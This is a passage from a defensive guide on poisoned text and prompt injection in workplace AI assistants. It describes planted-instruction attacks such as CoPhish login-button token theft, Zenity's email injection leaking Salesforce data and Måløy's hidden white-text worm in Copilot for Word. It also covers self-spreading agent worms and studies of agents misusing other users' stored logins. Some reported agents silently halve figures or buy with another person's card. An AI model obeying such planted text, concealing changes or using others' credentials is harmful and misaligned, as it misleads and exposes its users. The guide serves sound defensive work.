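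| Who can edit it? | The maker and anyone the maker adds as a co-owner | Give an account each level of sharing in turn, and try to change the instructions and download the files |
| Does an edit get a new check? | An automatic scan runs when the maker publishes | Change one harmless instruction, and note when users get it and whether anyone else hears of it |

The third test also matters for confidentiality. In 2024, co-owners of a Copilot Studio assistant could download the files its maker had uploaded, and Bargury listed guests among the people who might become co-owners.

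### Instructions from a maker or co-editor

Suppose Eve adds a sentence to Price Helper telling it to recommend the jackets she earns commission on. The assistant is supposed to obey its instructions, so she doesn't have to get a document retrieved or hide a command from a filter. Bob sees the recommendation but no source for it.

A maker can also use the assistant to steal access to users' accounts. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) describes a trap built from an ordinary Copilot Studio assistant. The link looks harmless because it leads to Microsoft's own service. The assistant has a built-in "Login" button, which its maker can point at any web address, including a page that asks the victim to grant access to their account. If the victim agrees, the assistant can send the attacker the resulting token, a digital pass that lets a program act for the user. Datadog sells security monitoring,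 but its advice requires no purchase. Staff should treat a login request inside a custom assistant as they would one in an email.

A co-editor inside the firm is harder to guard against than a stranger, because colleagues already have reasons to trust the assistant. The firm can allow fewer co-editors and have someone other than the author read each new instruction.

### Changes to a trusted file

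Alice checks the price list before she uploads it. Three months later, Eve replaces it with a version that has the same file name but one wrong discount. Price Helper now gives the wrong discount to everyone who asks.

The closest published evidence is RoyChowdhury and colleagues' tests of ordinary Copilot, in which a plain false report appeared next to the genuine one. Price Helper has only one price list, so its search will retrieve the wrong figure and nothing will contradict it. An edit that would produce a visible conflict in ordinary Copilot will therefore probably produce a confident wrong answer here.

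Makers are usually right to limit an assistant's sources to make it more reliable, but this also removes the chance that a second document will expose a mistake. For important figures, the maker can add an independent source that someone else controls, such as the finance team's approved discounts, and tell the assistant to report any difference between the two.

An edit to the original file reaches the assistant if the product keeps a link to the file, but not if it made a copy. To find out which it did, a tester adds a file containing a marker fact, changes the fact in the original and asks the assistant about it again over the next few days. If the answer changes, everyone who can edit the original can change what the assistant says.

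### The maker's login

When Alice connects Price Helper to the order system, she has to decide whose account it will use there. Let R(u) be the records that user u may open. With each user's own account, the assistant can show u only R(u). With Alice's account, it can show u everything in R(Alice), so the extra access is

R(Alice) \ R(u)

that is, the records that Alice can open and u can't. If Alice can open 12,000 customer records and each salesperson 300, her login gives every one of them access to 40 times as many records. It gives the same access to anyone who steals one salesperson's password. Permission trimming doesn't help, since the order system checks Alice's rights and finds them in order. Its log will probably also name Alice for whatever Eve looks up.

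Makers often choose this setting for convenience while testing and then publish without changing it. Microsoft lists it among ten common misconfigurations that it observes in practice. In Microsoft's example, a member of a support team connects a help-desk assistant to a customer database and turns off sign-in because the assistant is "only" for internal use. That assistant has more than half of the ten risks, and security teams often get no alert when somebody creates one like it.

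Sources disagree about whose login a Copilot Studio tool uses by default. TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* reports that a tool's connection uses the creator's login unless somebody changes it. Microsoft states in one post that tools use the end user's login by default, but in the same post calls the creator's login "the default setting of certain tools". It is safest to check every connection separately.

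An assistant with more access than it needs can give data to people who have no right to it. In 2025, researchers at Zenity built a replica of an agent by the consultancy McKinsey and emailed it planted instructions, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). The agent replied with customer data from Salesforce. The sender had no right to those records, so the agent must have used a connection it already had.

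Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. The original planted instructions no longer work. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggest it is mainly a filter for such instructions. A filter doesn't change what the agent can open, so a differently worded email might still succeed.

The security company Tenable reached a similar result with text typed into the chat. In its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), a simple prompt made an agent reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0. Both were demonstrations, not thefts from a real company. They show that the harm an assistant can do depends heavily on its permissions, whichever account supplies them.

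### Honest notes that change other people's answers

Some assistants store parts of earlier conversations and reuse them. If an assistant keeps one memory for all its users, a remark by one user can change another user's answer. Eve might ask Price Helper for prices without tax because she is writing to a wholesaler. If Price Helper stores this as its rule for quoting prices, Bob will also get prices without tax and may not realise it.

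Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. They measured it on two systems, both running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One answered questions about hospital records by writing database queries, and stored each question with the code that answered it. The other simulated a Slack workspace in which the assistant could see its whole history with all users.

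The researchers wrote 34 conventions, each sensible for the user who introduced it. They paired every convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject and ran each pair three times. They kept only tasks that the assistant completed correctly without the convention in its memory.

In one hospital example, a user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and added that, for one dashboard, microbiology cultures should count as tests. The next user asked the same question without that remark and got a list that included cultures. In the Slack workspace, one user accepted that the general channel was only for official announcements. Another user later asked the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members, and it chose a different channel with half the readers.

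The researchers then added a filter, a language model that rewrote each conversation before the system stored it. The model kept the task and the facts but removed personal preferences and local rules. If it couldn't separate the two, the system stored nothing. The table gives the share of later tasks that the convention changed.

| Test data | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
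| Hospital records (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |

The filter worked well in Slack, where the memory contained only conversation. In the hospital system it cleaned the text but not the stored code, where a rule about rounding costs survived. Conventions that shaped the whole approach to a task were the hardest to remove. On MIMIC-III the filter reduced their effect only from 44 to 41 per cent.

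On the eICU data, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers. On the more complicated MIMIC-III database, 41 per cent of the failures produced no answer, which a user would at least notice.

Yang and colleagues chose later tasks that a stored convention was likely to affect, so an office may see these effects less often than their rates suggest. The Slack test was also small, with nine conventions and at most 81 runs. Still, a firm that screens its assistants for malicious text would have passed all of these notes, because they came from honest users.

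### Another user's login in the memory

A stored note may contain a password. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied when an assistant uses one person's login while working for another. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail and payment apps with 99 invented users, and put all 763 logins from those users' histories into one store.

The search returned somebody else's login for 84.7 per cent of the apps that the tasks required, but the assistants rarely acted on it. An agent running a DeepSeek model used another person's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented each login as a fact about the current user.

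The danger appeared in a stress test in which the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's and presented the list as the user's own records. Agents on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, then used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. When the list also included the user's own login, the figure fell to 1 of 35 for DeepSeek and 0 for Sonnet 5.

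So and colleagues divide the chance of harm into three factors:

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(used, if exposed) × P(account changed, if used)

For DeepSeek in the stress test, this gives 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or about 29 per cent. A privacy check that only counts exposures treats the second factor as 1 and makes ordinary shared memory look far more harmful than it is. A check that only tests whether the task succeeded can miss the harm. In one run, the agent bought the requested earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

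The wording of the note made most of the difference. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account.

| How the memory presented the login | DeepSeek | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| As a record, with no owner | 31 | 31 |
| As a record, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 |
| As a record with no owner, plus a rule to use only the requester's logins | 13 | 25 |
| As a note about an earlier session, with no owner | 9 | 20 |
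| As the same note, naming the owner in the sentence | 0 | 1 |
| As the same note, naming the requester as owner by mistake | 13 | 19 |

Across both groups of tasks and all the models, adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. The name has to come from the system's record of who signed in, because a wrong name restored much of the misuse. When the memory held only the user's own logins, however, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with these notes.

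The stress test was deliberately unfavourable, and its memories mostly followed templates, so it doesn't estimate how often such mistakes happen in offices. So and colleagues regard owner names as a second layer behind access control. Only splitting the store by user removed the exposure itself. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar finding from another experiment with invented users, where separate stores, filtering by owner or checking the owner of each result could all block disclosure between users. A password shouldn't be in an assistant's memory or instructions. Microsoft advises makers to keep such secrets in a protected store that the assistant consults when it needs them.

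### Preferences that leak, and what sharing is worth

Separate memories prevent these errors but also stop colleagues from learning from one another. In September, *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shares notes on how to do a task, such as which details to check before booking a flight, but keeps each person's preferences separate.

They compared it with a version that also retrieved other users' preferences. That version reserved at least seven of ten places for the current user when enough preferences were available. It labelled the rest by source and told the model not to copy them into its actions, but some agents copied them anyway. One ordered a hot milk tea for a user whose own notes specified extra ice, because another user had once ordered it hot. Another booked business class for someone who should have had economy.

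The researchers looked for such cases among the failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences. They confirmed misuse in 3.45 per cent of 6,809 failures on everyday services and 3.38 per cent of 4,904 failures on coding. The rate varied widely by model, and Google's small Gemma 4 reached 10.69 per cent on coding. The confirmed service cases make up about 2.5 per cent of all service tasks, failed or not. A language model judged the failures, and a case counted only if three repeated verdicts agreed, so the true rate may be higher.

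In web navigation, agents that shared only methods across users got between 2.35 and 4.10 percentage points more steps right than agents that relied on their own user's history. The gain was smaller when users already had experience of the website. For one model, it was 4.10 points when the user had no such experience but another user did, 1.30 when users had their own experience for about half the tasks, and −0.13 when they had it for nearly all. Sharing methods therefore helps new employees most and experienced ones very little.

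The benefit also depended on the quality of the shared notes. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, which included mistakes, the system that shared notes lost 5.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the system without sharing. A team that wants a shared memory should let people add a method only after somebody has checked that it works.

### The publication checklist

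*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on assistants that keep information between sessions. It finds much more research on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or removing it. It recommends asking who may use each stored item, where it came from and how to undo its effects. The maker of a custom assistant can usefully ask the same questions before sharing it.

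1. Name an owner and a deputy who answer for the assistant. If 15 per cent of staff leave each year, about 28 per cent of assistants will lose a sole owner within two years (1 − 0.85²). Microsoft's inventory lists assistants whose owners have gone, but a deputy avoids the gap.
2. Freeze the files. The owner uploads a checked copy and replaces it on a fixed date. If the content changes too often for that, as stock levels do, the assistant can use a live source that only a few named people can edit.
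3. Use each person's own login for every connection. If a task needs a shared account, the firm should create one with the few rights that the task requires, so that the assistant never borrows a manager's. A tester with low access then asks for something that only the maker can open.
4. Keep a separate memory for each user, or turn memory off. To check, one test account tells the assistant to quote prices without tax, and another asks for a price.
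5. Keep a change log with the date, the editor, and the old and new text. Users should at least see when the last change took place.
6. Repeat the review after an edit. A reviewer can store a fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that software computes from the instructions, files and settings, and that changes if a single character does. If the current fingerprint differs, sharing stops until somebody has read the change. The fingerprint doesn't cover memory or live sources, which change all the time.
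7. Set an expiry date, such as six months. On that date the assistant stops working unless its owner renews it, and its stored logins lapse with it. Microsoft supplies a query that finds published assistants that nobody has used for 30 days, and those can go sooner.

Few firms can do all this for every assistant. An assistant that someone makes for their own use needs little more than the third item, while one that serves the whole sales division or can change orders needs all seven. In Copilot Studio, administrators can use the limit on recipients to enforce these different requirements. They might let makers share an unreviewed assistant with up to five colleagues and raise the limit once a reviewer has approved it. Makers may get round this by giving colleagues a copy to set up themselves, so the inventory should also show groups of near-identical assistants.

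## Keeping poisoned text out of newly written documents

When Price Helper gives Bob a wrong discount, he may ask Copilot to put it into a written offer. He then saves the offer on the sales site under his own name. Once the shared index includes the offer, the assistant can use it to answer anyone who asks about discounts. Even if Alice corrects the price list, the wrong figure stays in Bob's offer.

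Eve's false memo about fleece jackets can spread the same way. Deleting the memo would not remove her figure from Bob's market summary. Readers who would question a junior saleswoman's figure may accept it from the sales director. If three colleagues reuse the figure in their own reports, four documents by four authors will report a fall in sales and look like independent sources.

Such copies also make a firm's map of write access unreliable. Six people can edit the finance library, but if one of them drafts a budget note with Copilot, the draft may draw on a wiki page that 1,000 people can edit. Let W(d) again be the people who can write to document d, and let s₁ to sₙ be the sources the assistant used for it. The people who could have influenced d are

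W*(d) = W(d) ∪ W*(s₁) ∪ … ∪ W*(sₙ)

For the budget note, that means 1,000 people instead of six. The number returns to six only if one of those six people checks the note and vouches for its contents.

### The Copilot for Word demonstration

An assistant can copy a planted instruction into a new file as well as a false figure. Håkon Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, demonstrated this with Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, published the attack on 28 July 2026. It works as follows:

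1. An outsider shares a market analysis containing instructions in small white type. Readers don't see them, but Word removes colour and font size before it sends the text to the model.
2. An employee has Copilot draft a first-quarter report, with the market analysis among the sources.
3. Copilot halves every financial figure in the draft and copies the instructions into it, again in white. It mentions neither change.
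4. Someone uses the finished report as the only source for the second-quarter report. Copilot halves the figures in that draft and adds the instructions again.

By the fourth step, the market analysis is no longer involved. The poisoned text is now in a report that a colleague wrote inside the firm, so a rule against external files would not exclude it.

The employee doesn't have to choose the malicious file. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), in Måløy's test Copilot searched the user's OneDrive and included the market analysis, although it was outside the folder with the other sources. Word can base one draft on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, so a planted file has many chances to be included.

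Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Its first mitigation, a new editing feature released on 3 April, blocked his original wording. Six days later he succeeded with new wording, this time telling Copilot to change the financial figures. Microsoft's second mitigation, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy repeated the attack on the newer GPT-5.6. He then offered Microsoft two more weeks, and published 144 days after his first report. He wrote that this type of flaw "remains exploitable at the time of publication".

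Microsoft told the technology site The Register, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher," according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. The company said it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards and advised customers to review AI-written content before using or sharing it, but gave no date for a complete fix. Microsoft may have meant only the wordings that Måløy had reported, whereas he was writing about every attack of this kind. His claim rests on his own tests, which other researchers can't repeat exactly because he withheld the full instructions.

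Måløy doubts that a better model would solve the problem, because a model has to read the hostile text to judge it, and reading it may already influence the judgement. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* quotes his objection that adding a second model to watch the first would lead to "LLMs all the way down". His argument shows that such a check can't be certain, but not how often it would fail, and a filter that stops most attempts would still slow the spread.

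The attack also has practical limits. The published reports describe no use of it against a real organisation, and The Hacker News found no entry for it in the public catalogue of flaws. In *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, an article for the security vendor Gridinsoft, Smith stresses that nobody has shown the attack to start when someone only receives, previews or opens the file. At each step, someone must draft or edit with Copilot while the poisoned file is among its sources.

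The result applies to Copilot as it was on 28 July, so a firm should test its current version. A tester can put a false marker fact in a source file on the closed test site, ask Copilot for several drafts and count how many repeat it. This measures how often Copilot copies false claims without releasing instructions that copy themselves.

### Worms in the laboratory

Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, called Måløy's attack the first hidden white text he had seen that deliberately copies itself. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi had already demonstrated self-copying instructions for email in 2024, with a worm called Morris II. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes how they sent a planted email to an AI email assistant, which stored it for later searches. When the assistant retrieved the email to write a reply, it took data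 from other emails and put the planted text into its reply, which then infected the recipient's assistant. A second version hid the instructions in an image and made the assistant forward it.

Morris II spread through email assistants that automatically stored incoming messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) studied agents that also keep working without a user's request. These agents store notes and tasks in files, reread the files on a schedule, and post in shared channels such as Slack. Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the makers were still working on fixes.

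Zha and Wang sent one message from an ordinary account. The agent wrote the planted text into one of its own files, read it again at the next scheduled time and posted it where another agent would see it. In all three frameworks, the text passed along a chain of three agents without anyone intervening after the first message. It also crossed from one framework to another. Every attempt succeeded with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these are older, small models, and they leave a wider comparison of models to a later version.

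Removing single permissions helped only partly. Without the right to send messages, an agent stayed infected but couldn't pass the text on. Without the right to write files, it passed the text on but didn't keep it. Zha and Wang therefore propose to block a sequence of events instead. If outside text enters file f at time t₁, the model reads f at t₂ and takes a risky action at t₃, their rule forbids

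t₁ < t₂ < t₃

Software outside the model labels a file when outside text enters it, then withholds that file from the model while the model is allowed to take risky actions. The model can't remove the label from its own output. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules if the software catches every read and labels every file written under outside influence. In their tests on one framework, the rules stopped all the attacks they had demonstrated.

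Office staff usually work with separate assistants, which exchange information only through the files their users share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, simulated this arrangement in 36 invented settings, such as a software team and a customer-support desk, with 3 to 12 people each. Each person's assistant had a private memory and acted only when that person asked it to read, write or edit a file.

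Each run began with one poisoned file. For the attack to spread, an assistant that read the file had to store the attacker's goal in its memory and later write it into an unrelated file that somebody else's assistant would read. The goals ranged from a harmless preference for a brand of cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

| Model | Reached at least one assistant | Reached a second in the chain | Reached a fourth | Average share of assistants that stored the goal |
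|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% of runs | 57% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

These rates were achieved under conditions that favoured the attacker. The planted text instructed each assistant to send its new files to a website the attacker controlled, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. Without that website, the assistants shortened or reworded the text, and the attack weakened with every step. The software they ran on, OpenClaw, could contact most public websites by default and didn't check what entered its memory. Måløy's attack on Word needed no such website, but he followed it through only two reports.

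The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model. Tuning took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they stopped after 571 for Grok 4.6 because of the cost. By then, the attack on Grok 4.6 reached a second assistant in about a fifth of runs. A resistant model therefore makes an attack more expensive, which may be enough to protect an ordinary firm from an outsider with little to gain.

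In larger simulations with 30 people and three poisoned files, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and at least 90 per cent of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The longest chains of infection had eight steps. Of the infected assistants, 53 per cent infected no others, while the most active 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. One file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it.

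### When a carrier spreads

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one patient infects. The same measure works for documents. If colleagues use a carrier as a source for n new drafts, and the assistant copies the instructions into each with probability p, one carrier produces on average

R = n × p

new carriers. Suppose colleagues reuse a typical report in 4 drafts. If the assistant copies the instructions 40 per cent of the time, R is 4 × 0.4, or 1.6. The first carrier leads to 1.6 more, those lead to 2.56, and the fifth round adds about 10. If the assistant copies them only 20 per cent of the time, R is 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and the chain dies out.

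A chain that dies out can still do damage. At 0.8, the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …, or 5 documents including the first, so four colleagues' files are wrong before it ends. A chain with R above 1 can also end early by chance. If each of the 4 drafts independently becomes a carrier with probability 0.4, the probability q that the whole chain dies out satisfies

q = (0.6 + 0.4q)⁴

The relevant solution is about 0.23, so nearly a quarter of such chains would stop without anyone doing anything.

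In the larger simulations, assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The average fell below 1 later, when few clean assistants were left. A firm can't use these figures as its own, because the researchers chose the number of people and who passed files to whom.

None of these experiments measured how often staff in a real organisation reuse an AI-written file as a source, how often the assistant copies planted text into the new file, or how often a colleague notices. An average number of reuses could also mislead, because a few files may account for most of the reuse. If 90 of a firm's 100 files are never reused and the other 10 are each reused 40 times, the average is 4. Checking those 10, which might include the budget template and the standard offer, would protect the firm almost as well as checking all 100.

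A false figure can spread without a hidden instruction, and its p may well be higher, because the assistant is supposed to copy figures from its sources.

### Checks before a new file enters the index

An imperfect check can still end a chain. If reviewers catch a share c of the carriers before anyone reuses them, R becomes n × p × (1 − c). If R is 1.6 without review, catching more than 37.5 per cent of carriers brings it below 1. Individual readers need better protection, because each report that gets through may still contain wrong figures.

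**Revealing hidden text.** Word's Document Inspector finds text formatted as hidden, but Smith notes that it misses white text on a white background. To reveal white text, a reviewer can make a copy of the document and either set all the text to the Automatic font colour or save the copy as plain text. Saving as plain text also reveals type too small to notice. For large numbers of files, software can compare the stored text with an image of the page, as in the check on job applications.

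**The reviewer has to compare figures with the original accounts**, because a manipulated report can be consistent with itself. If Copilot halved Alice's regional revenues of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million, the total would halve too, and the sums would still add up. Spot checks would probably catch this, since every figure is wrong. But checking 5 of 40 figures finds a single altered figure only 12.5 per cent of the time, so the reviewer should check every figure that a decision depends on. For an edited document, Word's comparison tool shows what Copilot changed.

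**Recording the source files.** Måløy suggests that generated documents carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. The record wouldn't stop an attack, but it would let an investigator trace the attack from file to file and find the derived files that need cleaning. As with labels on outside text, the software has to write this record, not the model. Until the product does so, a document's author can list the files used, including any that Copilot chose by itself. After a few months, the lists also show how often staff reuse each file, which is the n in the formula.

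**New files should stay out of search until someone has reviewed them.** The author saves the draft in a separate library that the assistant doesn't search, and the reviewer moves it to the searchable one. A firm that built its own assistant can instead store an approval mark with each passage and filter by it. Approval should apply to one version of the file, because Microsoft's index picks up later edits immediately.

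In Copilot, the hold on unapproved drafts is incomplete. Hiding a site may not keep out files that the person asking has recently used, and a colleague who receives the draft by email can attach it to a new Copilot request. Staff therefore need to know not to use an unapproved draft as a source, even if nothing technical prevents it.

A person other than the author should review the draft, because the author has probably read it too often to notice a wrong number. An assistant can help by listing the draft's figures next to those in the accounts, but it shouldn't approve the file, for the same reason that Zha and Wang don't let a model remove the label from its own output.

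### What the delay costs

Holding back new files can cause wrong answers. If the finance team changes a discount on Monday and the new price list waits for review until Thursday, the assistant gives the old discount for three days. A poisoned price list is probably much rarer than an ordinary price change, so a firm that held every file for several days might cause more errors than it prevented.

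Reviewers' time also costs money. Suppose the sales division produces 60 AI-written files a week and fully checking each one takes 15 minutes. Checking them all would take 15 hours, which few divisions would accept. If only 12 of the files state prices, budgets or rules that colleagues act on, checking just those would take 3 hours. Meeting notes and first ideas can go into the index immediately, as long as the assistant marks them as unreviewed when it uses them.

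Reviewing the 12 that matter on the same day adds little delay, because new files on shared SharePoint sites may take a day to reach Copilot's index anyway. Reviewers can take urgent changes first. A firm with its own assistant could also have it mention that a newer file is awaiting review and name the owner, without including anything from the file. Bob would then know to call the finance team before quoting the old discount.

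A firm that records source files can use its reviewers' time better by having them check only files that reach a reuse limit. The software could let the assistant use an unreviewed file for, say, two drafts by other people, then withhold it until someone has checked it. If the assistant copies planted text into 40 per cent of drafts, each poisoned file would produce 0.8 new ones on average, so the chain would tend to die out even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. Most files would never reach the limit and would need no review. At a copying rate of 60 per cent, the average would be 1.2, and the firm would have to lower the limit to one draft.

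## Choosing defences for the whole organisation

Reviewing new drafts catches poisoned text at only one point on its way to Bob's answer. The firm can also keep the text out of the index, scan it on arrival, mark it as data for the model, and look for planted instructions when Bob asks his question. After the model has read the text, software can restrict what the assistant does, and a person can approve the result. Few firms can afford every layer, and the evidence on them is uneven. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 28.4 per cent of the literature on RAG security as work on poisoning attacks and 14.9 per cent as work on general defences.

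In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but concedes that nobody yet knows how to detect planted instructions deterministically.

### What the assistant may search

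Leaving a source out of the search is a deterministic defence, because the model can't repeat or obey text it never receives. Microsoft advises Copilot administrators to limit sites to specific groups, approve a short list of sites for search, and delete old and unused files. Deletion also removes honest mistakes, such as Alice's draft with last year's figures.

Arceo and Narsing's permission gate stopped every leak in testing, which is still the best result for a search filter. However, the gate limits who can read content, and protection against planted text depends on how many people the firm removes write access from.

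Exclusions have gaps that an administrator may not expect. Microsoft says the Copilot rule that excludes items by sensitivity label covers only emails sent since 1 January 2025, so labelling an older email doesn't exclude it. Copilot can also read any shared mailbox that its user has delegate access to, such as a complaints address that strangers write to.

Excluding outside material does not affect Eve. Microsoft's rule for external email leaves internal messages in the search as a trusted source. Office 365 IT Pros points out that colleagues' messages can be wrong too, and assumes they are correct only "for the sake of discussion".

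### Scanning on entry

Organisations that keep email in the search can still scan messages before they reach a mailbox. Microsoft (2026) has added a scanner for this to Defender for Office 365, its email security product. Defender treats a message with planted instructions as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it automatically. The scanner is on by default for customers with Defender's Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. Its public preview began in July 2026, and Microsoft moved the general release from early September to early October.

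Microsoft's notice gives no detection rate. The scanner covers email only, so it doesn't check a file that Eve saves in SharePoint. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) recommends licensing any shared mailbox that receives outside email, and using the scanner together with the rule that keeps external email out of Copilot. The scanner checks messages before delivery, while the rule also covers mail that arrived earlier and doesn't require Plan 2.

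A firm might want to scan its existing files as well. In an invented example, it has 2 million documents, of which 20 are poisoned. Its scanner detects 95 per cent of poisoned documents and raises a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of sound ones, which sounds impressive. The scan produces

20 × 0.95 = 19 correct alarms

1,999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 527 is correct. At three minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, and reviewers will probably start dismissing alarms without much thought long before they finish. When the thing sought is very rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces most of the alarms, which is known as the base-rate problem. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 sound documents.

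Adding a second scanner with the same error rates would leave 68 alarms, 18 of them correct, but only if the scanners made mistakes independently. Scanners trained on similar examples tend to misjudge the same documents, such as the security team's own training slides on prompt injection.

### Which alarms to read first

The firm can rank alarms by how sensitive the topic is and how many people's searches have returned the document. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms concern prices, payments, safety or access rights, and searches have returned 15 per cent of those documents in the past three months. If reviewers read only these, 150 false alarms remain. Correct alarms are more likely to remain, because an attacker writes a document to be found. If 8 of the 19 correct alarms remain, reviewers have 158 alarms to read, of which about one in twenty is correct. Reading them takes about eight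 hours.

The other 11 poisoned documents can do little harm until a search returns them. The software should therefore keep every flag. When a search first returns a flagged document on a sensitive topic, the software should leave that document out of the answer until someone has reviewed it.

Sensitivity should count for more than reach. Eve may share her memo with Bob alone, which gives it a reach of one, but Bob decides whether the firm stays in the northern market. Reach is more useful for ranking alarms on the same topic. For example, a flagged expenses policy that has appeared in 400 people's searches deserves attention before one that has appeared in three people's.

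### Why insiders are harder

Scanners rely partly on where a text came from, and Eve's origin is in order. A simulation from September 2026 shows what follows from this. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, built a system that checks each note before an AI agent stores it in long-term memory, and then accepts it, sends it to a person for review or quarantines it. With their weights, the risk score is

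risk = 0.25(1 − T) + 0.30r + 0.20a + 0.15d + 0.10s

T is trust in the source, from 0 for an unverified outsider to 1 for a verified employee. The other terms also run from 0 to 1:

- r is the danger that a classifier sees in the wording.
- a is the share of the affected systems, weighted by importance, that the writer has no right to change.
- d is the projected damage to security.
- s is the share of all systems affected.

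The system quarantines a note that scores 0.70 or more. For a verified employee, the first term is zero, and the fourth is too, because the projected damage is also multiplied by 1 − T. The highest possible score is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60, so no note from a verified employee can reach the threshold.

Roy and Basu ran 1,000 scenarios generated by GPT-4, of which 300 were attacks, as if one verified insider had written them all. The system quarantined none, whatever access rights they gave the insider. They intended this because they wanted a person to review dangerous notes from staff. But the review step also weakened as the insider gained access. When the insider had full access, the best of four classifiers still sent 91 per cent of the doubtful notes to review, but the worst sent only 2.7 per cent and the system stored the rest.

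The system detected every attack from outside because one rule quarantines everything from an unverified outsider, so the result is little evidence that the system can judge content. A firm that applied that rule to its mailboxes would quarantine every first enquiry from a new customer. The researchers also wrote ten pairs of nearly identical notes, such as a request with and without the owner's approval, and no classifier judged more than three pairs correctly.

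The experiment concerned an agent's memory, not a shared index, but an office faces the same difficulty. Eve knows the firm's vocabulary and which memo Bob trusts, and anyone who steals her password gains her verified status. Automatically quarantining staff documents would also disrupt work, since a false alarm could hide a price list that 40 people need that morning.

Trust would be more useful if it depended on the subject as well as the person. Eve is a good source on what customers say about torn sleeves, but the firm has no reason to accept her word on regional revenue. If the assistant accepts revenue figures only from the finance library, nobody has to judge her honesty.

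### Marking retrieved text as data

After the search, the software can mark retrieved passages so that the model treats them as material to read, not instructions to follow. Microsoft calls its method Spotlighting and describes three versions:

- Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the retrieved text.
- Datamarking inserts a special symbol throughout the text, so that every part of it looks different from the user's words.
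- Encoding converts the text into a code that the model can read but that nobody would mistake for an ordinary request.

Each version includes a standing instruction to the model not to obey anything inside the marked text. According to Microsoft, the versions differ in how easy they are to build, how well they prevent injection and how much they interfere with the task. For example, a small model may summarise encoded text badly.

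Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence. Its 2025 post refers readers to a 2024 paper for measurements, but that paper tested models that firms have since replaced. The post also mentions a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked such defences with over 370,000 prompts, but it doesn't give the success rate. Ye and colleagues found in 2026 that a model judges a text's source more by how the text sounds than by its tag, which is a reason to expect failures.

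Firms that build their own assistants can add marking cheaply. But marking doesn't stop the assistant from giving Bob Eve's false revenue figure, because it only labels her memo as data, which the assistant still uses to answer him.

### Detection when someone asks

A detector can also inspect the retrieved passages just before the model reads them. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Copilot uses classifiers of this kind at several points, and firms can add Prompt Shields to assistants they build. Microsoft researchers have also developed TaskTracker, which examines the model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.

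False alarms do less harm at this stage, because the software can drop a passage without asking anyone. If it retrieves ten passages and wrongly drops 0.5 per cent of sound ones, the chance that an answer loses at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. The loss won't matter for most of those answers, but it will if the missing passage is Alice's memo.

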